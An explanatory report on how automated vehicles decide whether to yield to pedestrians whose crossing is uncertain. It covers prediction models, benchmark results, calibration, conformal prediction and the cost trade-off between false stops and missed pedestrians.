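# Automated vehicles that yield when unsure about pedestrians: safety, false stops and traffic delay

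## What does an automated vehicle do when it is unsure whether a pedestrian will cross?

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck in which hardware and software do the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. In a driverless one, nobody on board has to be ready to take over. When an automated vehicle is unsure whether a pedestrian will step into the road, developers commonly have it slow down, stop or send a question to a remote human. This protects pedestrians but also causes unnecessary stops, which hold up traffic and sometimes create new dangers.

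Suppose a person is standing at the kerb beside a crosswalk with no traffic light, looking at a phone. A driverless car is 60 metres away and travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), so at that speed it will reach the crosswalk in about four and a half seconds. A gentle stop, at 3 m/s², takes 30 metres, and a hard one, at 7 m/s², takes about 13. The software therefore has a little over two seconds to work out whether the person will cross if the car is to stop gently, and about three and a half if it is to stop hard. In practice it has less, because the computing and the brakes take time too.

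### From sensors to brakes

The robotaxi company Waymo (2017) explained driving to the public as a series of questions, including what is around the vehicle, what will happen next and what the vehicle should do. Engineers usually divide the software along similar lines, into detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Uncertainty can arise at any of these steps, and an error in an early step carries through to the later ones.

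An automated vehicle detects pedestrians using lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and cameras. Software groups the measurements into objects and classifies each one. The uncertainty at this stage is whether an object at the kerb is a person. This is rarely hard to determine in daylight with a clear view, but it gets harder when the person is in a crowd or behind a parked van. Waymo's February 2022 blog post *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* mentions intersections with up to hundreds of pedestrians, many partly hidden, where the sensors may pick up only the leg or arm of someone getting out of a car.

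Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next, which gives each person a path, a speed and a heading. Someone standing still has almost no path, so the software has to use other cues to direction, such as posture. Waymo's engineers reduce the body to a few "key points", mostly joints, because the rectangular box that detection software traditionally draws around a person does not show whether that person is standing or sitting. According to Waymo, the direction of the head often indicates where people plan to go, and the orientation of the body shows which way they are already heading. Our pedestrian's head is bent over a phone, so its direction is almost useless for predicting where the pedestrian plans to go.

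An automated vehicle has to predict both what a pedestrian wants and what they will do. The pedestrian may be waiting for a lift, checking directions before crossing, or letting the car go by first. Waymo acknowledges that people may not do what they signal. It gives the example of pedestrians in San Francisco who wait at the very edge of a crosswalk, look as if they are about to walk in front of the car, and then cross behind it.

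Planning turns the predictions into a path and a speed. It adds its own uncertainty, because a pedestrian who sees the car will react to what it does. Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues built a small model of one vehicle and one pedestrian at an intersection without traffic signals. They treated intent as a hidden variable and used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when part of the situation cannot be observed. In their model, slowing down gives the vehicle more time and also shows the pedestrian that the way may be clear.

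### Wanting to cross and crossing

Crossing intent is a pedestrian's wish to cross the road within the next few seconds, whether or not they act on it. Crossing action is actually entering the road within that time. Someone who spends those seconds waiting for a gap in traffic intends to cross but does not enter the road.

Waymo's patent application *Pedestrian crossing intent yielding* (2023) gives each its own score. In the example design, a neural network takes in the three most recent lidar frames of a patch of ground 10 metres square, the three most recent camera images, and a map of lanes and marked crossings. It also takes in the person's position, distance from the roadway, speed, acceleration and heading over the past few frames. Separate encoders condense the different kinds of input and a further network combines them, producing both scores in a single pass.

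Training such a network requires examples with known answers. For the action score this is easy, since the driving log shows what the person did. Nobody can observe intent, so the inventors infer it from what happened afterwards. If someone held back at first and then crossed at the first safe opportunity, a human labeller marks the intent as true. (Someone who wanted to cross, lost patience and walked off would presumably go down as having had no intent, so the labels are themselves a little uncertain.)

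The software then compares the scores with thresholds in a fixed order:

1. If the intent score falls short of its threshold, the prediction is that the person will not cross, on the reasoning that nobody crosses without intending to.
2. If the intent score passes, the software checks the action score against a second threshold, which may be set at a different level. A score that falls short means that the person is likely to wait for traffic.
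3. If both pass, the prediction is that the person will cross. A third score, in some versions, then separates crossing in front of the car from crossing behind it. "In front" means that the person gets to the place where the two paths overlap before the car does.

Suppose the person with the phone scores 0.6 for intent and 0.15 for action, and both thresholds are 0.5. (These numbers are invented because the application gives none.) Intent passes and action fails, so the software predicts that the person wants to cross but will wait. If the scores are sound probabilities, which is far from certain, the chance that the person steps out, given that they want to cross, is 0.15 / 0.6, or one in four. The application allows the car to carry on in this case, or to brake if a courteous driver would probably yield. If both scores had passed, the car would brake for a predicted path in front of it,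 but might not need to do anything for a path behind it.

Whether pedestrians step out depends partly on whether the car slows. A planner that had only the action score could predict that a pedestrian will wait, keep the car's speed, and so make the prediction come true. Its predictions could be accurate even if the car never yielded to anyone at the kerb. The intent score gives the planner a reason to slow for a pedestrian who wants to cross, even when the action score predicts that they will wait.

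A later Waymo patent, *Pedestrian intent yielding* (Mneimneh, Dorsey and Yan, 2024), goes further in this direction. The system it describes feeds the intent prediction into another model, along with features of the person and the vehicle. That model estimates the likelihood that the vehicle should yield because of the person's intent, and the system uses this estimate to make a decision before the vehicle reaches the crossing point. The estimate is a judgement about how the vehicle should drive rather than a forecast of what the pedestrian will do.

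Other researchers use the words differently. In *Spatiotemporal Relationship Reasoning for Pedestrian Intent Prediction*, intent means the future action of crossing or not crossing, which this report calls crossing action. NC State University's *Human Cognition Models to Inspire AVs in Interaction Scenes* treats intention as a commitment to certain actions within a time limit. A reported accuracy for predicting "intent" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

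A patent shows that a company considered a design worth protecting, but it doesn't prove that the company's cars use it. There is separate evidence that Waymo's cars do something broadly similar. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post found that they often did not yield to him at a marked crosswalk, and in one week he recorded more than a dozen that failed to stop. According to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, company representatives told him that the software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. This does not establish whether the cars use two scores or where any threshold lies.

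### From carrying on to pulling over

The vehicle's mildest response to the person with the phone is to continue at 30 mph while its sensors keep tracking them. This is reasonable as long as the vehicle can still stop comfortably.

The next option is to lift off the accelerator. Two seconds of coasting at 1 m/s² slow the car from 30 mph to about 25.5 and shorten the gentle stop from 30 metres to about 22. This gives the car nearly one extra second to see whether the person looks up, and adds almost no delay. Braking to a walking pace gives it more time, and both people at the kerb and drivers behind will notice. The step after that is to stop completely and wait until the person crosses, walks away or is clearly staying put.

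If the pedestrian keeps standing there, the software may have no good way to end the wait. Some designs then use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers the vehicle's questions or suggests a path while the automated system does all the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard usually known as J3016, gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane appears too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. With a pedestrian, the assistant would judge whether someone is waiting to cross or only reading messages. The car stops before the assistant answers, because there is hardly time for the exchange in the two seconds available to a car still moving at 30 mph. If the assistant steered or braked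 in real time, SAE International would call it remote driving, a separate category.

The most drastic response is to give up the trip and seek a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when the vehicle cannot continue. How it stops depends on the vehicle and the place. According to *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt on the spot.

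This last response belongs to a different category from the rest. A "fallback" is what a vehicle does when it judges that it cannot safely continue its normal driving. SAE International uses the word more narrowly than ordinary language might, only for responses to a failure that keeps the system from driving reliably or to departure from the operational design domain. That domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, times of day and so on) for which the developer designed the system. A person looking at a phone is neither a system failure nor a departure from the domain. Under the same standard, normal operation includes responses to urgent, safety-critical events, even an emergency stop for someone who leaps off the kerb.

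The line between yielding and fallback can depend on the developer's choices. If a company excluded streets full of people leaving a stadium from its operating conditions, for example, its car would have grounds for fallback when caught in such a crowd, while another company's car would just drive slowly. A bystander would find the two hard to tell apart. But the yielding car sets off again once the way is clear, while the car in a minimal risk condition is no longer driving normally and may need help before it moves.

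J3016 does not specify which of these a car should do at a crosswalk. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), is explicitly not a safety standard. Binding rules are coming from the United Nations, where a forum in June 2026 approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of the resulting texts, a draft regulation on vehicle approval, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a draft of the accompanying guidance, which would allow the car to end its trip in several ways, from stopping in its lane to driving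 to the nearest parking spot. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) had already objected to the same permissiveness in J3016, arguing that a stop in a live lane should count as a failure if only the automated system itself kept the car from reaching the shoulder.

### Two ways to be wrong

A vehicle that acts on uncertain predictions will make two kinds of error. A false stop is a stop or marked slowdown for a pedestrian who would not have crossed in front of the vehicle. A missed pedestrian is one who does cross in front of the vehicle and for whom it did not yield in time. This does not always lead to a collision, because the pedestrian may jump back or the vehicle may swerve. The developer sets a yield threshold, the predicted probability of crossing above which the vehicle yields. With a given set of predictions, lowering the threshold reduces missed pedestrians but increases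 false stops.

Fowler wanted to cross, so he stepped onto a marked crosswalk and waited to see what the car would do. It drove past, although he had reason to expect it to yield. A developer who counted only missed pedestrians and false stops would record no error, because Fowler did not walk in front of the car, as a missed pedestrian in the strict sense would, and the car did not stop.

Designers tend to favour false stops mainly because they do much less harm than missing a pedestrian and are easier to undo. An unneeded stop usually delays the passengers and the drivers behind by a few seconds, and the car can then move off again, whereas a missed pedestrian may be injured or killed. A car that brakes early can release the brakes if the person turns out to be waiting for a lift, but a car travelling at 30 mph within 13 metres of the crosswalk can no longer stop short of it, even if it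 then correctly predicts that the person will cross. Slowing down also makes the person's intention easier to judge, because the car has more time to watch and the person can respond to it. The argument is strongest for a brief slowdown on a quiet street and weaker where stopping is itself hazardous, for instance with fast traffic close behind.

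## Can the vehicle tell when its prediction is unreliable?

Models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross can flag some of their own errors, mainly in scenes that differ from their training data. They can also be wrong without any sign of doubt, for instance when a parked car hides half of a person, so a yield threshold is only as reliable as the predicted probability it uses.

### How researchers train and test the predictors

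Most published crossing predictors learn from two collections of dashcam video. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips from North America and Europe. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has about six hours of footage, all from Toronto in clear weather. Both include a box around each pedestrian and labels for what the person did. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that PIE also separates the intention to cross from the act. The standard test covers only whether the pedestrian crosses, even in papers that call this "intent".

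*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) uses that standard test. The model receives 16 video frames, about half a second, and predicts whether the person will start to cross one to two seconds later. If the person steps out just as a car travelling at 30 mph arrives, the car is 13 to 27 metres away at the moment of prediction, already too close for the gentle 30-metre stop. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that a car could yield smoothly. The model also takes about 0.2 seconds to run on a consumer graphics card, not counting detection and tracking, and the car travels another 2.6 metres in that time.

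Landry and Akhloufi's model is right for 93% of pedestrians on PIE and 89% on JAAD, and *Understanding Interaction as You Need* (Yu, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 95% and 93%. But most people in the videos don't cross. In the full JAAD set, only 490 of the 2,580 pedestrians do (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*). A program that always answered "will not cross" would be right for 81% of the pedestrians in that set but would miss everyone who crosses.

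Recall, the share of crossers that the model correctly identifies, is more informative. Landry and Akhloufi report recall of 88% on PIE and 82% on JAAD. Yu and colleagues don't report it, but their other figures imply about 87% on PIE and 72% on JAAD. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-crossers for whom the model predicts a crossing. Landry and Akhloufi don't give this rate, but it can be calculated from their recall, their precision (the share of crossing predictions that were right) and the proportion of people who crossed. It is roughly 6% on PIE and 10% on JAAD, if the test set has the same proportion of crossers as the full dataset.

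Those rates mean that among 100 pedestrians from JAAD, about 19 cross, the model catches 15 or 16 of them, and it raises about eight false alarms. On a street where only five people in 100 crossed, it would catch four and raise about ten. (A false alarm becomes a false stop only if the car acts on it.)

Test results can depend even more on which pedestrians are included. JAAD also has a smaller version, in which most people are crossing or about to cross. The full version adds 2,100 people who are away from the road, according to *TrajFusionNet* (2025). *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) lists two older models with precision of only 0.27 and 0.42 on the full version. For the worse model, nearly three in four crossing predictions were false alarms.

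### Three meanings of "confidence"

The crossing probability is the model's estimate of how likely a particular person is to cross. Many papers use "confidence" for the probability of the model's chosen answer, so a crossing probability of 0.10 means a confidence of 0.90 that the pedestrian will not cross. Neither number identifies the source of the uncertainty.

Uncertainty that comes from the scene itself is called aleatoric. For example, a pedestrian with a phone may not have decided yet whether to cross, and more training data would not remove that doubt. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has seen too few scenes like the current one. In *Navigating uncertainty*, Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained in the UK, where people drive on the left, and then used in the Netherlands.

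An ensemble is one way to tell the two apart. The developer trains several networks separately and compares their answers. Suppose five networks all give a pedestrian 0.40. They agree that the scene is ambiguous. If they give 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, the average is still 0.40, but the training data evidently left room for very different readings. The total variance of the yes-or-no outcome splits accordingly:

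p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability from network i, and p̄ is the average. The total is 0.24 in both cases, but it is all ambiguity when the networks agree, and splits into 0.168 ambiguity and 0.072 disagreement when they don't. Five networks take about five times the computing of one, so some developers use Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less computing. It runs a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off. With either method, predictions learned from the same videos can contain the same errors, so they can agree and still be wrong.

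Another approach measures how far a scene lies from the training data. The network condenses each scene into a list of numbers, and the software computes the distance between that list and the training average. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together, so an unusual combination counts for more than a large but common deviation. It has no upper limit, and a value can be interpreted only by comparing it with other values from the same model.

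A variational model represents each scene as a probability distribution instead of a single point. KL divergence measures how far this distribution is from a standard bell curve, and the model's designers can treat a large value as a warning that the prediction may be unreliable.

### Checking the probability

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the people given a 20% chance of crossing should cross. To check this, researchers sort predictions into bins by probability and plot the average prediction in each bin against the share of people who crossed. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two values, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If 100 people are given a 20% chance of crossing and 30 of them cross, that bin has a gap of 10 percentage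 points.

Developers often correct general overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw score by a constant, chosen on held-out data, before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.10 becomes 0.25. The ranking of pedestrians by probability stays the same, so temperature scaling can't identify which individual predictions are wrong.

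Good calibration alone is not enough. A model that gave every pedestrian in JAAD a 19% chance of crossing would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting which pedestrians will cross.

A yield threshold uses the predicted probability of crossing, so a developer needs that number to be calibrated. Good calibration of the model's confidence in its chosen answer (cross or not cross) doesn't establish this. Suppose a model gives 100 people a crossing probability of 0.8 and 70 cross, and gives another 100 a probability of 0.2 and ten cross. It overstates the chance of crossing by ten percentage points in both groups. Yet its chosen answer is right for 70 people in the first group and 90 in the second, or 80% overall, which exactly matches its stated confidence of 80%.

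### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the truth. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for crossings:

1. The developer sets aside cases that the model did not learn from, say 99 pedestrians whose behaviour is known.
2. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
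3. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The general rule, which *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out, is to take the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the error rate that the developer will accept.
4. For a new pedestrian, the set includes every answer whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

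Suppose the cut-off is 0.65 (an invented figure), so any answer with a probability of at least 0.35 goes into the set. If a pedestrian's crossing probability is 0.40, the set contains both "will cross" and "will not cross", which means the prediction is uncertain. If it is 0.23, the set contains only "will not cross".

The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α, however poor the model is, although a poor model produces more sets that contain both answers. The guarantee depends on the set-aside cases and the new case being exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Random draws from the same streets under the same conditions meet this requirement.

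The guarantee is also an average over all pedestrians, which is a serious weakness here. If 19 people in 100 cross, the prediction sets could be right for all 81 who stay but only nine of the 19 who cross, and still reach 90%. The guarantee doesn't hold for every batch of cases set aside for calibration, either. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested the split method on vehicle paths and found that it reached its target on average, but not reliably for individual calibration sets.

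When conditions change, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a robust version that still holds if the change stays within a known limit, but a developer entering a new city would have to know that limit in advance. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports average coverage of 90.9% on pedestrian scenes absent from the model's training data, after recalibration on half of each new scene. This approach therefore helps only if a company can collect local data before it launches.

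The car's own driving can also break the assumption. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that a planner that accounts for uncertainty drives differently from the one that gathered the calibration data, and other road users respond differently to it. If a car starts slowing for pedestrians it is unsure about, more of them will probably cross.

### Four scenes from one model

Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, built a predictor that gives a crossing probability along with both a KL divergence and a Mahalanobis distance. They used the PSI datasets, in which human annotators judged each pedestrian's intent and explained their reasons in words. They describe four scenes from the larger version, PSI 2.0:

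| Scene | Crossing probability | KL divergence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking over a marked crosswalk, car stopped | 0.78 | 0.055 | 26.5 |
| Person with lower body hidden by parked cars | 0.23 | 0.053 | 26.8 |
| Crowd of pedestrians and vehicles | 0.24 | not given | 47.6 |
| Person paused near parked cars | 0.40 | 0.075 | 119 |

Almost any sensible rule would flag the prediction for the paused person as unreliable, because the probability is middling and the distance is more than four times that of the clear case. The partly hidden person is more worrying. Parked cars cover the legs, which are a good guide to whether someone is about to step out, yet both uncertainty figures are about as low as in the clear case. A rule based on those figures would have treated the prediction of 0.23 as reliable.

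Ashayer and colleagues don't say whether the 0.23 figure was wrong. They describe only the person on the crosswalk as crossing and give no outcome for the other three, so the low figures for the hidden person and the crowd may have been correct. The hidden and paused scenes come from the same video, 28 frames apart.

The distance may be low because parked cars often hide people's legs. The distance measures how unusual a scene is, and an ordinary scene can still lack the information needed for a good prediction. A low yield threshold would have worked better here than an uncertainty alarm. With a threshold of 0.2, the car yields in all four scenes but makes more false stops elsewhere, while with the usual 0.5 it yields only to the person already walking across.

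Another example, a crowded scene with a distance of 2,330, has the opposite problem. It had no written annotations, so the model had only numerical inputs, and at least some of the distance may reflect the missing text rather than the street scene. A car on the road has no human annotator to describe each pedestrian's hesitation, so it would need other software to supply those descriptions.

Four scenes are anecdotes, but the same authors also tested the distance across the whole dataset. Take one wrong and one right prediction at random from PSI 2.0. The wrong one has the larger distance 66% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. For KL divergence the figure is 53%, which is barely better than chance. When the researchers discarded the fifth of cases with the largest distances, accuracy on the rest rose from 70.8% to 75.2%. (Their abstract gives the gain as 0.4 points, apparently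 a slip for 4.4.)

Those percentages amount to 292 errors in 1,000 predictions. Discarding 200 predictions removes about 94 errors along with 106 correct answers. The signal has some value, but 198 errors, about two-thirds of the total, remain among the predictions the system keeps.

The calibration results are harder to interpret. For PSI 1.0, the smaller dataset, Ashayer and colleagues call the model nearly calibrated but report an error of 0.36 for the crossing probability. Under the usual definition, the error cannot exceed about 0.30, the square root of their average squared gap between prediction and outcome (0.093). They may have compared crossing probabilities with the share of correct answers instead of the share of people who crossed. The error for the chosen answer is only 0.05. On PSI 2.0, temperature scaling cut the error for the crossing probability from 0.31 to 0.19, but these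 figures may have the same problem. It is therefore unsafe to assume that 40% of people like the paused pedestrian go on to cross.

### At night, behind obstacles and in new places

PIE has no night footage and JAAD has three night clips. For *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) collected night-time dashcam video from six cities. They tested two general-purpose AI models, both since superseded, and five human volunteers on 115 two-second clips, 32 of which led to a crossing.

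| | Crossers missed (of 32) | False alarms (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 11 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 31 |
| Humans, on average | about 5 | about 9 |

The test had no daytime comparison, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from darkness. Specialised predictors might do better. The test was lenient in that it covered only people the detection software had found. In one Madrid clip, both models and all the volunteers were wrong about someone standing still at the kerb. The person was waiting for a traffic light that the clip did not show, and crossed when it turned green.

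*Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) reports how models performed with up to five of their 15 input frames blanked out. When the missing frames were scattered, the accuracy of an older model called PCPA on PIE fell from 83% with one missing to 70% with five. A newer model designed to reconstruct the gaps stayed at about 90%. This is encouraging, but five frames last a sixth of a second, and a parked van can hide someone for much longer. The blanking also removed the whole person, whereas the cars in the scene above hid only the legs. The newer model also wrongly predicted a crossing in one case where the car's own motion made a stationary pedestrian seem to drift.

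Moving a model to a new place hurts accuracy more consistently. Gesnouin and colleagues trained 11 predictors on one of two datasets, JAAD or PIE, and tested them on the other. All 11 performed worse on the new dataset, and some did worse than random guessing based on how many people cross.

Landry and Akhloufi tried a milder version, training one model on both datasets. Recall fell from 88% to 74% on PIE and from 82% to 62% on JAAD. They had to remove the car's speed from the inputs because JAAD doesn't record it as a number. In a separate test, removing speed alone lowered PIE recall to 76%. Removing it barely changed recall on JAAD, so the drop there must have another cause.

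The dependence on vehicle speed is a concern. Human drivers slow down for people they expect to cross, so a model can infer the driver's judgement from the speed. In one case Yu and colleagues describe, their model raises the crossing probability as the vehicle slows. In an automated car with no human driver, the speed would partly reflect the model's own earlier decisions.

Calibration also seems to worsen when conditions change. Gesnouin and colleagues compared several ways of improving it. Temperature scaling was the best on familiar data, with an average error of 0.042, but its error doubled to 0.085 under changed conditions, worse than nearly all the others. A variational method did best under those conditions, at 0.042. The change was fairly mild, because the test averaged three networks and one of them had been trained on the home dataset. The test doesn't measure a clean move from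 one country to another, since JAAD already mixes continents, but it gives a company little reason to expect probabilities tuned in Phoenix to stay calibrated in London.

### What a confidence signal can trigger

An uncertainty alarm is best used to trigger mild responses that are easy to reverse. In the PSI 2.0 test, slightly more than half of the flagged predictions were correct, so a car that stopped at every flag would often stop unnecessarily. Easing off the accelerator is a better response, and it helps most when the scene is ambiguous, because a pedestrian who has paused will soon either move or stay put. If the scene is unfamiliar, watching for another second may not help, and the better responses are to drive the whole street more slowly, ask a remote assistant once the car has stopped, and save the recording for later training.

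The alarm can't determine whether the vehicle should stop or go, because it doesn't indicate which way the prediction is wrong. That choice depends on how likely the pedestrian is to cross, and on how bad a false stop would be compared with missing a pedestrian.

The car also should not drive less cautiously just because a prediction has not been flagged as uncertain. In that test, two-thirds of the errors were among the unflagged predictions. The system also has no crossing probability or uncertainty score for a pedestrian the sensors have not detected, so it cannot flag that risk. To protect people hidden behind a parked van, for example, the car needs a separate rule that limits its speed according to how much of the kerb it can see.

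## How much doubt should make the vehicle yield?

Even a small chance that a pedestrian will cross justifies yielding when the vehicle is close. If a missed pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the vehicle should yield when the chance of crossing is above about 0.1%. A vehicle further away can carry on and keep watching, because it can still stop gently later. Doubt about the prediction itself matters mainly when another second of watching could resolve it.

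### Weighing the two errors

Take a single choice between yielding and carrying on, which the vehicle cannot revise later. Let p be the probability that the person crosses in front, C_stop the cost of a false stop and C_miss the cost of a missed pedestrian. Correct decisions cost nothing. Yielding is a mistake only if the person does not cross in front, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_stop. Carrying on is a mistake only if the person does, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The vehicle should yield when

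p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_stop

which rearranges to

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss).

With costs of 1 and 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. (A stop takes time even when the person does cross. Charging for every stop, not just the false ones, moves the threshold to 1/1,000, which makes no practical difference.)

The formula can also be used to check a threshold that has already been chosen. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a missed pedestrian is no worse than a false stop, and a threshold of 0.2 is right only if a missed pedestrian is four times as bad. Few people would defend either of those safety judgements.

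The ratio of 1,000 is an illustration. C_miss averages the harm from all misses, from a startled step backwards to a death. If vehicles hit one missed pedestrian in 100, and a collision were 100,000 times as bad as a false stop, the ratio would be about 1,000. A ratio of 100 would put the threshold at about 1%, and a ratio of 10,000 at about 0.01%.

One stop protects everybody at the crosswalk, so p should be the chance that anyone crosses in front of the vehicle. If 20 people each independently have a 0.05% chance of stepping out, each person is below the threshold, but the chance that at least one steps out is about 1%, ten times the threshold.

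The formula assigns no penalty to driving past someone who wants to cross and has the right to. In the example of the person with the phone, the invented scores were 0.6 for intent and 0.15 for action. If passing someone who wants to cross were as bad as a false stop, and each had a penalty of 1, the expected penalty would be at least 0.6 for carrying on and 0.4 for stopping. The car should then yield even if there were no danger.

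The public datasets are too small to check whether a predictor's 0.1% estimates are accurate. If a perfectly calibrated model gave each of JAAD's 2,580 pedestrians a 0.1% chance of crossing, we would expect two or three to cross, too few to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%.

### Why the car does not stop for everyone

Even with a threshold of 0.1%, the car does not have to stop at every occupied kerb. When it is 60 metres from a crosswalk, it can carry on for a tenth of a second and then decide again. If the person steps out in that time, the car can still brake gently and stop short of the crosswalk. Carrying on for that moment therefore adds almost no risk at that distance, however high p is.

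This changes at the last point from which the car can still stop gently. The stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second, the distances are:

| Speed | Gentle stop (3 m/s²) | Hard stop (7 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 37 m | 20 m |
| 20 mph | 18 m | 10 m |

At 30 mph, the car can stop gently for a person who steps out when it is more than 37 metres away. Between 37 and 20 metres it has to brake harder, which is unpleasant for the passengers and risky if another driver is close behind. Inside 20 metres it cannot stop short of the crosswalk even with hard braking. The car covers those 17 metres in 1.3 seconds, and in that time the expected harm from a miss goes from negligible to very high.

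For the person with the phone, p is 0.15, which is 150 times the threshold. The car doesn't need to brake yet at 60 metres, but by 37 metres, 1.7 seconds later, it should be braking unless p has fallen sharply. For most people on a pavement, p does fall sharply before the car gets that close, because they keep walking along the street or turn away from the kerb.

Slowing early gives the car more time to watch the pedestrian. Suppose it starts braking from 30 to 20 mph, at 3 m/s², when it is 60 metres from the crosswalk. When it reaches 20 mph, it is still 37 metres away and needs only 18 metres to stop gently. It can therefore watch for another 2.1 seconds, or 4.1 seconds in total instead of 1.7. If nobody crosses and the car speeds up again after the crosswalk, the slowdown adds about two seconds to the trip. If the car does hit someone at 20 mph, it has less than half the kinetic energy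 it would have at 30.

### How many false stops is a miss worth?

An invented street shows what a lower threshold does in practice. A car passes 1,000 people near the kerb, 50 of whom cross in front of it. It yields whenever the predictor raises an alarm, and the developer can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Missed pedestrians | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
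| Moderate | 95% | 10% | 2.5 | 95 |
| Cautious | 99% | 30% | 0.5 | 285 |

Compared with the moderate setting, the cautious setting avoids two missed pedestrians and adds 190 false stops, or 95 extra stops per miss avoided. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false stops, the weighted total of misses and false stops falls from 2,595 to 785. The moderate setting is preferable only if a miss counts as less than 95 false stops.

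The threshold formula gives the same answer. The cautious setting makes the car yield to 192 more people, of whom two cross. That is just over 1%, which is the threshold for a cost ratio of about 95.

The number of false stops per miss avoided depends heavily on how many people cross. If only five of the 1,000 cross, switching to the cautious setting avoids 0.2 misses and adds 199 false stops, or 995 per miss avoided. That is close to break-even if one miss counts as much as 1,000 false stops. A developer who chose a setting at a busy crosswalk and kept it on an ordinary street could therefore be accepting ten times as many false stops for each miss avoided. A threshold on a calibrated probability would not need adjusting, because p would already be lower where few people cross, but a raw network score is not guaranteed to fall in this way.

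Even where the cautious setting is clearly right, it looks wrong to passengers and the drivers behind. On the first street, 285 of its 334.5 stops, or 85%, are for people who would not have crossed in front of the car. Passengers and drivers notice these unnecessary stops, but not the two people the car would have failed to yield to on a less cautious setting.

### Does low confidence matter beyond the probability?

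When a car makes a single, final choice using a calibrated probability, it should not take extra care just because the prediction is shaky. Suppose five networks each give one pedestrian a 0.05% chance of crossing, while for another pedestrian four give zero and the fifth gives 0.25%. The average is 0.05% in both cases, so carrying on has an expected loss of 0.5, against about 1 for stopping, and the car should carry on both times. The expected loss from carrying on rises linearly with the probability of crossing, so the spread around the average doesn't affect it.

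A model's confidence in its prediction is also a poor guide to how difficult the decision to yield is. The model is least confident when the probability that the person will cross is 50%, but the car should clearly yield then. The decision is closest when the probability is 0.1%, and the model is 99.9% confident that the person will not cross.

Doubt can still matter when the car can revise its choice. Suppose two people each have a 5% chance of crossing. One is walking towards the kerb and will soon either turn along the pavement or step out. The other is standing at the kerb with a phone and may stay there. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1, stopping at once has an expected loss of 0.95 for either person. Suppose that easing off for a second adds a loss of 0.2, still leaves room for a gentle stop, and lets the car rule out 80% of the walkers who are not going to cross. If the car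 then stops for the rest, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.39. With the phone user, the extra second may bring no information. The expected loss is then 0.2 + 0.95, or 1.15, so stopping at once would be better.

The value of waiting depends on what is likely to happen in the next second, which ordinary confidence scores don't measure. Braking can help because pedestrians respond to it. Dang (2026), in *Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning*, put drivers and pedestrians together in virtual reality and found that the vehicle's distance and acceleration influenced the pedestrians' decisions most.

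The second argument for extra care, poor calibration, is weaker than it looks. If a model gives people in unfamiliar scenes a 0.05% chance of crossing and 1% of them cross, the car should yield to them because the true rate is 1%, rather than because the model is unsure. The remedy is to measure how often such people cross and correct p. Without that measurement, added caution is guesswork, because they might just as well cross less often than predicted.

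An uncertainty flag like the one Ashayer and colleagues tested can't replace that measurement, and at a threshold of 0.1% it would make little difference, because about a quarter of their unflagged predictions were also wrong. Unless nearly all of those errors were false alarms, the car should yield with or without a flag.

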